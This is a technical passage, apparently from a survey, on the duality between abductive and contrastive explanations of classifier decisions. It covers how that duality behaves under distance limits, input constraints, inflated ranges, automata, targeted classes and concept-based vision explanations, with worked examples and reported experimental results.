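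Now suppose the changes can add up to at most 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 still flips the class, so {1} is a CXp. But if $x_1$ stays at 1, $x_2 + x_3$ can rise only from 2 to 3, and the class stays the same. The only AXp is therefore {1}.

We can also work out the explanations for every other $l_1$ distance. Lowering $x_1$ below 0.5 flips the class. Flipping the class without changing $x_1$ takes a total change of more than 2.

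| Distance $\epsilon$ | CXps | AXps |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | none | the empty set |
| above 0.5, up to 2 | {1} | {1} |
| above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2,3} |

The guarantee is weaker than before because it holds only if the free features stay within a set distance of their original values. In the image experiments below, the limit on each pixel's change is between about 1% and 15% of its range. Fixing the pixels in an AXp therefore keeps the prediction the same under small changes to the other pixels, but an image that shares only the AXp's pixels may get a different class.

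When distance is the number of changed features, the CXps within $\epsilon$ are the ordinary CXps with at most $\epsilon$ features. The bank requires a steady income (feature 1) and either low debt (feature 2) or a guarantor (feature 3), so an applicant with all three has the CXps {1} and {2,3}. If at most one feature can change ($\epsilon = 1$), only {1} remains, so a steady income alone guarantees approval. If $\epsilon$ is the total number of features, the definitions are the same as the original ones.

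#### More distance can mean fewer AXps

Huang and Marques-Silva say that the number of AXps never decreases as $\epsilon$ grows, but another example in their paper contradicts this. In it, two features range from 0 to 1, and the instance (1,1) has class 1. The points (0.5,0.5), (0,1) and (1,0) have class 0. Suppose that every other point has class 1, and that distance is the larger of the changes to the two features.

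- With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the only point in range with class 0 is (0.5,0.5), which changes both features. The only CXp is {1,2}, so the AXps are {1} and {2}.
- With $\epsilon = 1$, the points (0,1) and (1,0) are also in range, so changing either feature alone can flip the class. The CXps are {1} and {2}, and the only AXp is {1,2}.

Below 0.5 there is only one AXp, the empty set. The number then rises to two and falls back to one.

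The paper proves that as $\epsilon$ grows, the number of weak CXps never falls, because a point within $\epsilon$ is also within any larger distance. The number of weak AXps therefore never rises. As a result, the smallest AXp never gets smaller, and the smallest CXp never gets larger.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) points out that any non-constant classifier with real-valued features has points on the boundary between two classes. An instance at such a point has a CXp for every $\epsilon$ above 0, because there are points of a different class at arbitrarily small distances from it.

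### Robustness checkers as oracles

A robustness checker looks for an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ of an input, or proves that there is none. Researchers have held a competition for these tools since 2020, and the tools have become much faster. A checker can serve as the oracle if it lets us fix some features at the instance's values and always gives the right answer.

If a checker times out on a feature while we are shrinking an AXp, we can keep that feature fixed. The result still guarantees the class within $\epsilon$, but it may not be minimal. A timeout is a bigger problem when we are listing all the explanations. Without an answer, we cannot tell whether the seed's fixed features contain an AXp or its free features contain a CXp, so MARCO can't rule the seed out.

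Huang and Marques-Silva tested the idea on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units, over ten times as many as exact methods had handled before. They used the Marabou checker to find one AXp for each of three points per network. But these networks have only five input features, so a decision has at most ten AXps, and 32 oracle calls would test every subset. The size of the list becomes a problem with images, which have hundreds or thousands of pixels.

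#### MARCO with a checker

Izza and Marques-Silva described a version of MARCO that uses a robustness checker, but did not test it on listing explanations. They did so in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, published a year later. The checker tests each seed by looking for an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ that changes only the free features. If there is one, the algorithm shrinks the free features to a CXp, and otherwise it shrinks the fixed features to an AXp. The rest works as in ordinary MARCO.

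Shrinking pixel by pixel takes one call per pixel, so the paper starts with a binary search. We put the pixels in some order and search for the fewest we must free, counting from the front, for an adversarial example to appear. The last pixel freed belongs to the CXp, and all the pixels after it can stay fixed. We then repeat the search on the pixels before it until the CXp is complete.

The paper's method, SwiftCXp, runs up to 30 of these checks in parallel. Towards the end, it also takes a group of up to 30 free pixels and tests fixing each one separately. If fixing each one alone would rule out every adversarial example, they all belong to the CXp, and the method adds them all at once.

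The table gives averages for finding one CXp, with a limit of four hours. The networks classify handwritten digits or traffic signs. The paper describes them as dense or convolutional but does not report how many units they have.

| Network | $\epsilon$ | Pixels in the CXp | Seconds, SwiftCXp | Seconds, binary search | Binary searches that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, dense | 0.15 | 216 | 68 | | 100% |
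| Signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 130 | 18 | | 100% |
| Digits, dense | 0.08 | 186 | 588 | 611 | 20% |
| Digits, small dense | 0.08 | 66 | 91 | 75 | 35% |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 572 | 933 | | 100% |

SwiftCXp found a CXp in every test. Its main advantage is avoiding timeouts. On the two networks where binary search often finished, the average times were similar, although SwiftCXp used 30 processes and binary search only one. Binary search was also a weak baseline, because it saves calls only when the CXp is small. On the larger dense digit network it averaged 1,235 calls, while testing the pixels one at a time would have taken 784.

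#### How long the full lists must be

Izza and Marques-Silva then listed CXps for two of the networks, stopping at 100 per image. This took 253 seconds on average for the small convolutional sign network and 7,133 seconds for the dense digit network. For one traffic sign, the CXps had 59 pixels on average, and the 100 together contained only 160 different pixels.

The duality gives a minimum length for the complete lists of explanations. A minimal hitting set never has more elements than there are sets to hit, because each element must hit at least one set that no other element hits. Since each CXp is a minimal hitting set of the AXps, a CXp with $s$ features implies that there are at least $s$ AXps.

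CXps for the convolutional digit network averaged 572 pixels, so a typical image has at least several hundred AXps. Finding 572 AXps would take about six days if each took as long to find as a CXp did, and an image could have far more than 572.

The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that if an AXp has $s$ features, there are at least $s$ CXps. A list of 100 CXps is therefore incomplete if any AXp has more than 100 pixels.

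### Bounding the smallest AXp

If we can't compute a full list, we may still want an AXp with as few features as possible. An incomplete list of CXps can give a lower bound on its size.

Take any collection of CXps for a decision, and let $h$ be the size of a minimum-size hitting set of that collection. Then every AXp has at least $h$ features. The reason is that an AXp hits every CXp, including those in the collection. It is therefore a hitting set of the collection, and no such set has fewer than $h$ elements. $\blacksquare$

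If a hitting set of size $h$ guarantees the class, it is a minimum-size AXp, as with MARCO's minimum-size seeds. Otherwise it leads to a new CXp, and the bound never falls as the collection of CXps grows.

A few CXps may be enough to prove that an AXp has minimum size. In the earlier example, the bank has 20 routes to approval and the applicant meets all 40 conditions. The first conditions of all the routes form one CXp, and the second conditions form another. These two CXps share no features, so every AXp needs at least two features. The two conditions of any one route guarantee approval, so they form a minimum-size AXp. We can prove this without finding any of the other 1,048,574 CXps.

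The bound also holds if the collection contains weak CXps, because an AXp hits those too. The features that an adversarial example changes form a weak CXp. A program that finds adversarial examples can therefore give a valid lower bound even if it cannot prove that none exist. But a weak CXp may contain unnecessary features, which can make the bound lower than it needs to be.

#### From texts to robots

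In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues used hitting sets to find small explanations of text classifiers, with words as the features. They limited how far the words outside the explanation could change, two years before Huang and Marques-Silva's general definition. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) groups these two approaches and lists La Malfa's method among those that save time by looking for several counterexamples at once.

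In 2023, Bassan and Katz applied similar ideas to neural networks in *Towards Formal XAI*. Their search tests single features first, then pairs, and so on, skipping any set that contains a known CXp. Networks are often sensitive to small changes, so small CXps tend to be easy to find. Small CXps are also the most useful for bounding the size of an AXp from below. The feature in a CXp of size one must be in every AXp, and the CXps of size two are the edges of a graph whose smallest vertex cover gives a lower bound.

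*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to networks that choose a sequence of actions, such as those that steer a robot. An explanation here is a set of features at particular steps whose values guarantee the whole sequence of actions. The rules for how one step leads to the next are hard constraints, so the duality still holds.

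Suppose a robot takes two steps, and feature 3 always has the same value at both. Changing feature 3 could change the second action, but it would have to change at both steps. The CXp therefore contains feature 3 at step 1 and feature 3 at step 2. Fixing it at either step hits this CXp. If we explained each step separately, we might fix it at both.

Checking the whole sequence at once requires a copy of the network for every step, which makes the oracle much slower. Bassan and colleagues instead find the CXps of each step separately. They then work backwards to see whether changes at earlier steps could make each CXp possible, and compute a minimum-size hitting set of the results. They compared this method with two others on 931 sequences of up to 14 steps in GridWorld, where an agent with eight input features crosses a grid. Each method had three hours per step, and its averages cover only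 the sequences it solved.

| Method for finding a minimum-size explanation | Seconds | Features | Sequences solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps at once | 405 | 14 | 29.8% |
| One step at a time, going forwards | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% |
| CXps, going backwards | 39 | 7 | 99.7% |

The CXp method was much faster and solved nearly everything. It also lists all the CXps of a sequence, which is practical here because each step has only eight features.

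The times are better evidence than the sizes, which are puzzling. All three methods should return minimum-size explanations, yet the first returned one with 32 features, while the CXp method never returned one with more than 16 and left only about three sequences unsolved. The averages of 14 and 7 are also hard to reconcile.

### The network sizes within reach in 2026

Exact explanations over the whole input space remain limited to small networks. The largest network that Gomes and colleagues tested had about 100 units. They first estimated the range of each class's score to reduce solver calls.

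The paper's example is a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. If $x_1$ stays fixed and $x_2$ varies from 0.2 to 0.5, the predicted class scores between 1.1 and 1.7 and the other class between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges do not overlap, so $x_2$ can be free. If $x_2$ stays fixed and $x_1$ varies from 0 to 0.7, the ranges are 0.2 to 1.4 and −0.3 to 0.9. The paper gives narrower ranges here, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. These ranges overlap, so the solver must check whether $x_1$ can be free, but it can use the estimated ranges to settle some of the on-off choices.

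For a digit network with six layers of eight units, this reduced the average time to compute one AXp from 459 seconds to 126. On some of the smallest networks, computing the estimates took more time than it saved.

#### Freeing many pixels at once

Much larger networks can be explained when there is a distance limit. Boumazouza and colleagues' method, FAME, avoids testing pixels one by one. Pixels that are each safe to free alone may still contain a CXp as a group, so FAME calculates how much each pixel could raise every other class's score relative to the predicted class's. It can free a group of pixels if their total contribution stays within the predicted class's lead over each other class.

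In the paper's example, the predicted class has a lead of 10 over class 1 and 20 over class 2.

| Pixel | Most it could help class 1 | Most it could help class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

FAME starts with pixel 3, which uses up at most 30% of either lead, and then adds pixel 1, which uses up at most 40%. Together they could reduce the lead over class 1 by up to 5 and the lead over class 2 by up to 11, so both can be free. Adding pixel 2 would bring the total for class 1 to 12, which is more than the lead, so pixel 2 stays fixed. FAME then recalculates the contributions with tighter limits on which other pixels can change, and looks for more pixels to free.

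The contributions are overestimates, so FAME may keep unnecessary pixels, which an exact tool, VeriX+, can then remove. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the time to find it, with $\epsilon$ at 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. The unit counts are for the hidden layers.

| Network | Units | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dense | 20 | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
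| Digits, convolutional | 840 | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Signs, dense | 20 | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 1,116 | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

Finding one minimal AXp for a network with about 1,100 units takes two to three minutes on a laptop-class processor. FAME alone is much faster, and VeriX+ found few or no pixels to remove from FAME's explanations. For the convolutional digit network, FAME's explanations were also smaller than the minimal ones that VeriX+ found alone. A minimal AXp can be much larger than the smallest one, and showing how far 114 pixels is from the minimum would require a lower bound from CXps.

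FAME's largest test was on a ResNet with over 4,000 units, which classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME's first pass freed fewer than six pixels on average, but repeated passes freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper reports a lower average, 241, for the complete method. That method adds a step that can only free more pixels, so the two figures probably cover different images. With either figure, the explanation keeps more than half of the pixels, some of which may be unnecessary.

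None of these studies lists every explanation for an image network of this size. Boumazouza and colleagues find one explanation per image, and the longest list in the other image experiments is the 100 CXps per image described above. For the convolutional sign network, the minimal AXps have 322 pixels on average, so a typical image has hundreds of CXps or more. FAME's estimates cannot replace the exact oracle in MARCO, because failing to prove a guarantee does not show that an adversarial example exists. Using a few concepts as features instead of hundreds of pixels would shorten the lists, but the explanations would then be about concepts rather than pixels.

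## Which changes to the definitions keep the relation, 2020 to 2026

Limiting the distance from the instance changes many explanations but leaves the duality intact. Researchers have changed the definitions in many other ways, and we can check each change against the two facts behind the general proof:

- **Upward closure:** adding features to a set that guarantees the prediction gives another set that guarantees it.
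- **Complements:** a set is contrastive exactly when the features outside it do not guarantee the prediction.

If both facts hold for the new definitions, the rest of the proof works unchanged. We only have to check upward closure for one kind of set, because it then follows for the other. Enlarging a contrastive set leaves fewer features outside it, and if the features originally outside could not guarantee the prediction, a subset of them cannot either.

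A variant of the definitions can break the duality if fixing an extra feature can destroy a guarantee, or if the contrastive sets are not the complements that the proof requires.

### Fewer possible inputs

Some combinations of feature values never occur. Suppose the bank in the loan example accepts collateral only from applicants with low debt, so nobody has both collateral and high debt. This leaves 12 of the 16 possible applicants. For the applicant with a steady income (1), low debt (2), a guarantor (3) and collateral (4), the explanations change as follows.

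| | All 16 inputs | The 12 possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AXps | {1,2}, {3,4} | {1,2}, {1,4}, {3,4} |
| CXps | {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} | {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,4} |

Collateral now implies low debt. The set {2,3} is therefore no longer a CXp, because losing low debt and the guarantor would leave an applicant with high debt and collateral. The set {1,4} becomes an AXp, because an applicant with a steady income and collateral must also have low debt, and a steady income with low debt guarantees approval.

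As with a distance limit, the duality still holds because we have only replaced "every point" with "every possible point" in both definitions.

However, minimality can be less useful here. Anyone with a steady income and collateral also has low debt, so {1,2} already covers every applicant that {1,4} covers. Both count as AXps because neither set contains the other.

Ignatiev and colleagues cite several papers on explanations with such constraints, including one that extracts the constraints from data. An extracted constraint may have exceptions, and the AXps guarantee nothing about inputs that violate it.

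#### Checking only a data sample

We can restrict the definitions further to only the inputs in a dataset, as the scoring tool nuSHAP does for complex models. The proof still works if we replace "every point" with "every point in the sample".

We can then find all the CXps easily, without a solver. For each sample point with a different class, we note which features differ from the instance. These features form a weak CXp, and the subset-minimal weak CXps are the CXps. There are never more CXps than sample points. Dualization then gives the AXps.

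But an AXp may no longer guarantee the decision outside the sample. Suppose the sample contains only two refused applicants, one who lacks a steady income and a guarantor, and one who lacks low debt and collateral. The CXps for the applicant with everything are then {1,3} and {2,4}, the same incomplete list as in the earlier example. The AXps therefore include {1,4} and {2,3}, although neither guarantees approval when all 16 applicants are considered.

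### Ranges instead of single values

An AXp fixes each feature at one exact value, which may not be very informative for a numeric feature. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) widens each value to a range or set of values that still guarantees the prediction.

Their example uses the grading model from earlier, where the score is 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework, or the project mark if that is higher. A score of at least 9 earns an A, and one from 7 up to 9 earns a B. A student who gets 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on homework and 8 on the project scores 8, which is a B.

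Raising either the quiz or the project mark to 10 would earn an A, so {quiz} and {project} are CXps. Every AXp must contain both, and together they guarantee a B, so {quiz, project} is the only AXp. (The paper mentions that considering the features in a different order would give a different AXp, but the duality rules this out.)

To inflate the AXp, we widen one range at a time:

1. Keep the project mark at 8 and raise the quiz mark in steps of 0.2. At 6.6, even full marks for the exam and homework give only 8.98. At 6.8 they give 9.04, an A, so the upper limit is 6.6.
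2. Lower the quiz mark. It can fall to 0, because the project mark alone secures a B.
3. Widen the project mark in the same way, which gives a range from 7 to 8.8.

As a result, a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantee a B. The features are unchanged, so the original duality still relates the sets of features.

#### A duality for values

We can also ask for a duality between the values themselves. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income, and anyone with a medium income and a guarantor. An applicant has a high income and a guarantor. The other possible values are "low income", "medium income" and "no guarantor".

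| Minimal sets of values to rule out to guarantee approval | Minimal sets of values to allow to make refusal possible |
|---|---|
| low income, medium income | low income |
| low income, no guarantor | medium income, no guarantor |

Each column contains exactly the minimal hitting sets of the other. Ruling out more values leaves fewer possible applicants, so if ruling out a set of values guarantees approval, ruling out any larger set containing it does too. Allowing a set of values makes refusal possible exactly when ruling out all the other values does not guarantee approval, so the two kinds of explanation are complementary.

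Inflating AXps produces only part of this table. The only AXp is {income}, and inflating it gives only the first entry on the left, a high income. The other entry, at least a medium income with a guarantor, restricts two features, so widening a one-feature AXp cannot produce it. Izza and colleagues also prove a relation between values, but they define every inflated explanation as starting from an AXp, so the list of inflated AXps is not always enough to recover all the contrastive sets in the right-hand column.

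Numeric features add another difficulty, because one AXp can have infinitely many inflated versions. If approval requires income plus savings of at least 100 thousand and an applicant has 60 thousand of each, an inflated version could require at least 40 thousand of income and 60 thousand of savings, at least 50 thousand of each, or any split in between.

#### Inflation in practice

Izza and colleagues tested inflation on random forests of 100 trees, using up to 200 instances per dataset. A tree compares a numeric feature with only a few thresholds, so they could treat the intervals between thresholds as a finite list of values. Inflating an AXp took 7.72 seconds on average. On the slowest dataset, it averaged 144 seconds, although finding the AXp took only 0.8 seconds. Inflating a CXp averaged at most 2.25 seconds on every dataset.

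The inflated AXps covered more inputs than the originals, by a factor of 7 for the Lending data, where an AXp had about two features, and by a factor of $4 \times 10^{21}$ for Spambase, where an AXp had about 19. The Spambase factor is so large because the increases for separate features multiply. The experiments inflated one explanation per instance and did not use either duality to list more explanations.

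### Letters in a word

A finite automaton reads a word one letter at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the word according to the state it ends in. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* treats each position in the word as a feature. An AXp is a minimal set of positions whose letters guarantee the result, and a CXp is a minimal set of positions where new letters can change the result.

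In the paper's example, the automaton rejects "accc". The only four-letter words it accepts are "abcd", "bccc", "bcda", and words formed by "ab", then any letter from c to z, then "e". Changing the first letter gives "bccc", so {1} is a CXp. Changing the second and fourth letters can give "abcd", so {2,4} is another CXp. The AXps are {1,2} and {1,4}, because no accepted word starts with "ac", and none starts with "a" and ends with "c".

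The paper lists these explanations with a version of MARCO that targets CXps. Each seed is a minimal hitting set of the AXps found so far.

| Round | Positions freed | Can the automaton accept? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | AXp {1,4} |
| 2 | {1} | yes, "bccc" | CXp {1} |
| 3 | {4} | no | AXp {1,2} |
| 4 | {2,4} | yes, "abcd" | CXp {2,4} |
| 5 | no seed left | | |

In round 1, the algorithm shrinks the full set of positions. Freeing the first letter would allow "bccc", so it stays fixed. The second and third can both be free, but freeing the fourth as well would allow "abcd". This leaves {1,4}.

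The duality also holds if a longer string can replace a free letter. With single-letter replacements, the "e" in "ceccd" is enough to guarantee rejection. If each free letter can become any string of one or more letters, the replacements can produce "abeeee", which the automaton accepts. The explanation then also has to include the "c" after the "e". Allowing more replacements can make rejection harder to guarantee, but fixing an extra letter still never removes a guarantee.

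#### Why not just follow the states?

Listing the states an automaton passes through can hide a simple reason for its result. Suppose an automaton accepts words of a's and b's whose $n$th letter from the end is "a". Any deterministic automaton for this rule needs at least $2^n$ states, but for any word with at least $n$ letters, the only AXp is the position of that letter.

The number of letters to change can also be misleading. Suppose an automaton accepts words that contain three a's in a row, and the word is "bbbbbb". Accepting it requires three changes, but the third and sixth letters alone guarantee rejection, because keeping them as b's leaves no room for three a's in a row.

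For a deterministic automaton, finding one AXp or CXp takes time proportional to the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the square of the word's length. The full list can still be exponentially long.

#### Network traffic, DNA and mazes

The researchers tried to list every explanation for each word within ten minutes, replacing each free letter with exactly one letter. Their largest automaton combined 98 patterns of suspicious file-transfer traffic and had 30,590 states. They also used randomly generated patterns, 810 DNA sequences of up to 2,000 letters, and mazes, where each letter of a word is one step of a path.

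Across the experiments, there were on average 50 AXps of 11 letters and 255 CXps of 15 letters. Many words had CXps of a single letter, so the researchers tried finding all of these before the main search. This helped a lot with network traffic and DNA but not with mazes.

| Search | Mean seconds for completed runs |
|---|---|
| Aiming at CXps | 23.97 |
| Aiming at AXps | 21.59 |
| Aiming at AXps, single-letter CXps first | 19.36 |

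These averages cover only the runs that finished, so they do not show which method is best for difficult words. Aiming at CXps did better on many of the hardest words, which had very many CXps, and this approach needs only one test for each CXp. About 1,000 maze runs reached the time limit.

A maze example also shows that counting AXps can mislead. A path of 13 steps has eight AXps. Its last step, a move right, is an AXp by itself because no successful path of that length ends with a move right. But that step is in only one of the eight AXps, so its formal feature attribution is 0.125, tied for the lowest among the relevant steps.

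### Aiming at one chosen class

If there are more than two classes, a person may want to know how to reach a specific one. A targeted weak CXp for class $q$ is a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of features that can produce that class:

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin \mathcal{Y}} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = q.$$

The 2020 theorem does not apply to these sets, because its contrastive explanations allow any class other than the current one. To find their partners, we negate the condition for the features outside $\mathcal{Y}$. A set $\mathcal{X}$ belongs to the other kind if

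$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq q.$$

These sets guarantee that the class is not $q$, whichever other class it may be. Fixing more features cannot undo this guarantee, so both facts hold. The minimal targeted CXps and the minimal sets that guarantee "not $q$" are therefore each other's minimal hitting sets.

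For example, the student with a B must lose marks on the project and on either the quiz or the exam to fall to a C.

| Question | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Why a B? | {quiz}, {project} | {quiz, project} |
| Why not a C? | {quiz, project}, {exam, project} | {project}, {quiz, exam} |

The project mark of 8 rules out a C by itself. The quiz and exam marks together also rule it out, because they contribute 7.5 points. Neither set guarantees a B, since a project mark of 10 or a perfect quiz could still lead to an A. The AXp {quiz, project} hits both contrastive sets in the second row but is not a minimal hitting set, because {project} alone hits them.

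The existing algorithm MARCO lists both kinds of set once we replace the hard constraint "the class is not $c$" in the contradictory formula with "the class is $q$", where $q$ is another class. With only two classes, the two constraints are equivalent, so we get the original theorem.

### When a high probability is enough

Explanations can be shorter if they only have to keep the prediction the same with high probability when the other features take random values. Arenas and colleagues studied such explanations for decision trees in 2022, and Izza and colleagues suggest combining them with inflated explanations.

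This version breaks the duality because it is not upward closed. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, all four inputs are equally likely, and only (1,0) has a different class from the instance (1,1). We require a probability of at least 0.7.

| Features fixed | Probability of the same class | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | yes |
| {1} | 0.5 | no |
| {2} | 1 | yes |
| {1,2} | 1 | yes |

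Fixing nothing is sufficient, but fixing only feature 1 is not, because it makes the one exception more likely. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore the empty set. If we define contrastive sets as the complements of insufficient sets, the only one is {2}, the complement of {1}. The empty set does not hit {2}, so the relation fails.

The usual shrinking method also fails. Suppose we start with both features and try to remove feature 2 first. This leaves {1}, which is not sufficient, so we keep feature 2. We then remove feature 1 and stop at {2}, although the empty set is sufficient.

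We could restore the duality by counting a set as sufficient only if every set containing it also reaches the threshold. In the example, this excludes the empty set and makes {2} the only minimal sufficient set. But we would have to check many larger sets, and the explanations could lose some of the brevity that motivated the change.

### Private copies of a feature

Neural additive models add up the outputs of several small networks, each of which takes only some of the features as input. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) define strong sufficiency, a stricter guarantee for these models. The prediction must stay the same even if a free feature takes different values in different small networks.

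In one example, one network takes features 1 and 2 as input, and another takes features 2 and 3. The prediction is positive if the total is at least 0. Features 1 and 3 stay fixed, and feature 2 is free.

| Value of feature 2 | First network | Second network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is 1 either way, so {1,3} guarantees a positive prediction. But if the first network uses 0 and the second uses 1, the total is −4, so {1,3} is not strongly sufficient.

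Strong sufficiency is upward closed, because fixing another feature only reduces the possible inputs to each network that uses it. However, the minimal strongly sufficient sets are not generally the minimal hitting sets of the ordinary CXps. Suppose features 1 and 3 never make any difference. The total is then always 1, so there are no CXps and the only AXp is the empty set. But strong sufficiency requires feature 2 to stay fixed, so the only minimal strongly sufficient set is {2}.

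The corresponding contrastive explanation is also {2}, because freeing feature 2 would change the prediction if the private copies could disagree. We could use MARCO to list both kinds of set, but some of the contrastive sets would describe changes that are impossible in any real input, so someone who changed the listed features could find that the prediction stays the same.

We accept a stricter guarantee because it makes explanations faster to find. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding a minimum-size ordinary explanation is extremely hard even when each small network sees only a few features. In the worst case, it takes exponentially many calls to a network verifier. With private copies, we can work out the most that each network could lower the total and add up the results, so the number of rounds of verifier calls grows only linearly in the worst case. In this example, the losses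 are 0 and 5. Their sum is more than the total of 1, so freeing feature 2 is not safe.

Across nine benchmarks, this method found smaller explanations than the usual approach of removing one feature at a time, often in less time. A minimum-size set under the stricter definition can be smaller than an ordinary AXp because an AXp is only subset-minimal. Every strongly sufficient set also hits all the ordinary CXps, so the lower bounds from the previous section still apply.

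### Concepts in an image

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts such as "harbour" and "forest", rather than pixels, as features.

A vision model turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last part (the head) uses the embedding to predict a class. Each concept is represented as a direction in the space of embeddings, obtained from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Erasing a concept means adjusting the embedding until it no longer points towards or away from that direction, while trying to leave the other concepts unchanged.

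An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, if we keep them, guarantees the prediction no matter which others we erase. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that can change the prediction if we erase them. With these definitions, each concept is a yes-or-no feature, and the duality holds for any model.

With 200 concepts, testing whether five of them guarantee the prediction means considering $2^{195}$ ways to erase the others. To avoid this, Canizales and colleagues assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They then need to run the head only once, with all the other concepts erased.

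If the assumption is false, this quick test is not upward closed. Keeping "harbour" alone might preserve the prediction "ship", while keeping both "harbour" and "forest" might not. The set {harbour} would then pass the quick test without guaranteeing the prediction.

#### Testing the assumption

For each of ten behaviours, such as correctly recognizing cars or mistaking rivers for crops, the researchers took 50 common explanations of each kind. For each explanation, they chose five images and added ten random concepts one at a time, repeating the quick test each time. If the head were monotonic, every test would succeed. The table gives the success rates for the eight behaviours with results for both kinds.

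| Model and behaviour | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, deer | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| ResNet18, cars | 72.2% | 87.2% |
| ResNet18, annual crops | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| VGG19, cats | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| VGG19, annual crops | 98.9% | 78.6% |
| ResNet18, trucks misclassified | 65.5% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18, rivers mistaken for crops | 52.5% | 90.0% |
| VGG19, lakes mistaken for pasture | 99.1% | 79.6% |

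Canizales and colleagues argue that these rates support the assumption "in a probabilistic sense". For abductive explanations, this overstates the evidence. A single failure proves that a set does not guarantee the prediction, and almost half of the tests failed for rivers mistaken for crops. Ten random additions also cover very few of the possible combinations, so an explanation that passed all ten may still not guarantee the prediction.

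The quick test is safer for contrastive explanations. The paper proves that it gives the same minimal contrastive sets as the full definition, even if the head is not monotonic. If erasing some or all of the concepts in a set changes the prediction, the erased concepts are themselves a contrastive set, so if the original set is minimal, they must be all of its members. The minimal hitting sets of these minimal contrastive sets are therefore genuine abductive explanations, but only if we have found every minimal contrastive set. Shrinking a set by removing one concept at a time can also stop too early when the test is not upward closed.

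#### What the concepts revealed

The experiments used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts and did not list every explanation. The MARCO-style search stopped after 250 rounds. For correctly recognized cars, it found about 43 abductive and 8 contrastive explanations per image with the researchers' own erasure method. Also testing explanations from other car images raised these numbers to 548 and 1,602.

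A few explanations applied to many images. For each of the four behaviours in the main results, there was at least one erasure method with which five or fewer explanations covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones.

Some explanations, such as {harbour} for ships and {forest} for deer, suggested that a model was relying on the background. Others, such as {fairy} and {coal} for annual crops, made little sense. These could reflect a flaw in the model, but they could also come from inaccurate concept directions or an erasure that changed other concepts. One erasure method often changed VGG19's predictions even when there was nothing to erase, so the researchers did not use it for that model.

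### From a possible change to a guaranteed one

A CXp makes a different class possible but does not guarantee it. For example, the student with a B has the CXp {quiz}, but raising the quiz mark to 10 results in an A only because the exam mark is also high.

The conjunctive counterfactual explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues, introduced near the start, provide the guarantee by combining a CXp with an AXp for a different input:

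1. Find a CXp, along with a point where changing its features gives a different class. This point is called the witness.
2. Find an AXp for the witness and its new class.
3. Change the features in the CXp to the witness's values, and keep the other features in the AXp as they are. All remaining features can vary.

For the student, the witness has a quiz mark of 10 and the other marks unchanged. Its AXp is {quiz, exam}, because full marks on both give a score of at least 9. The explanation is therefore "a quiz mark of 10 earns an A if the exam mark stays at 10, whatever the homework and project marks are".

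For this to work, the AXp of the witness must contain the whole CXp. The duality shows why it always does. Suppose we take the witness and change one of the CXp's features back to its original value. The result differs from the original instance on only part of the CXp, so it must have the original class, since otherwise the CXp would not be minimal. Each feature in the CXp can therefore flip the witness's prediction by itself. It is a CXp of size one for the witness, so it is in every AXp of the witness. $\blacksquare$

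Ignatiev and colleagues give a different proof that at least one AXp of the witness contains the CXp. They use this to speed up the search for the AXp by testing only the features outside the CXp.

A witness further from the boundary between classes can leave more features free to change. A quiz mark of 9 would also earn the student an A, with a score of 9.2, but a homework mark of 0 would then reduce the score to 8.7, so both the exam and homework marks would have to stay fixed.

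#### Times and sizes

The experiments on tree-based models mentioned near the start also covered small neural networks. They used one model of each kind for each of 21 datasets. The table gives averages per prediction, based on the first witness found.

| | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds for one AXp | 1.53 | 0.24 |
| Seconds for one CXp | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Seconds for one counterfactual explanation | 2.10 | 0.31 |
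| Features to change | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Features to keep | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Share of features free to vary | 58.3% | 17.4% |

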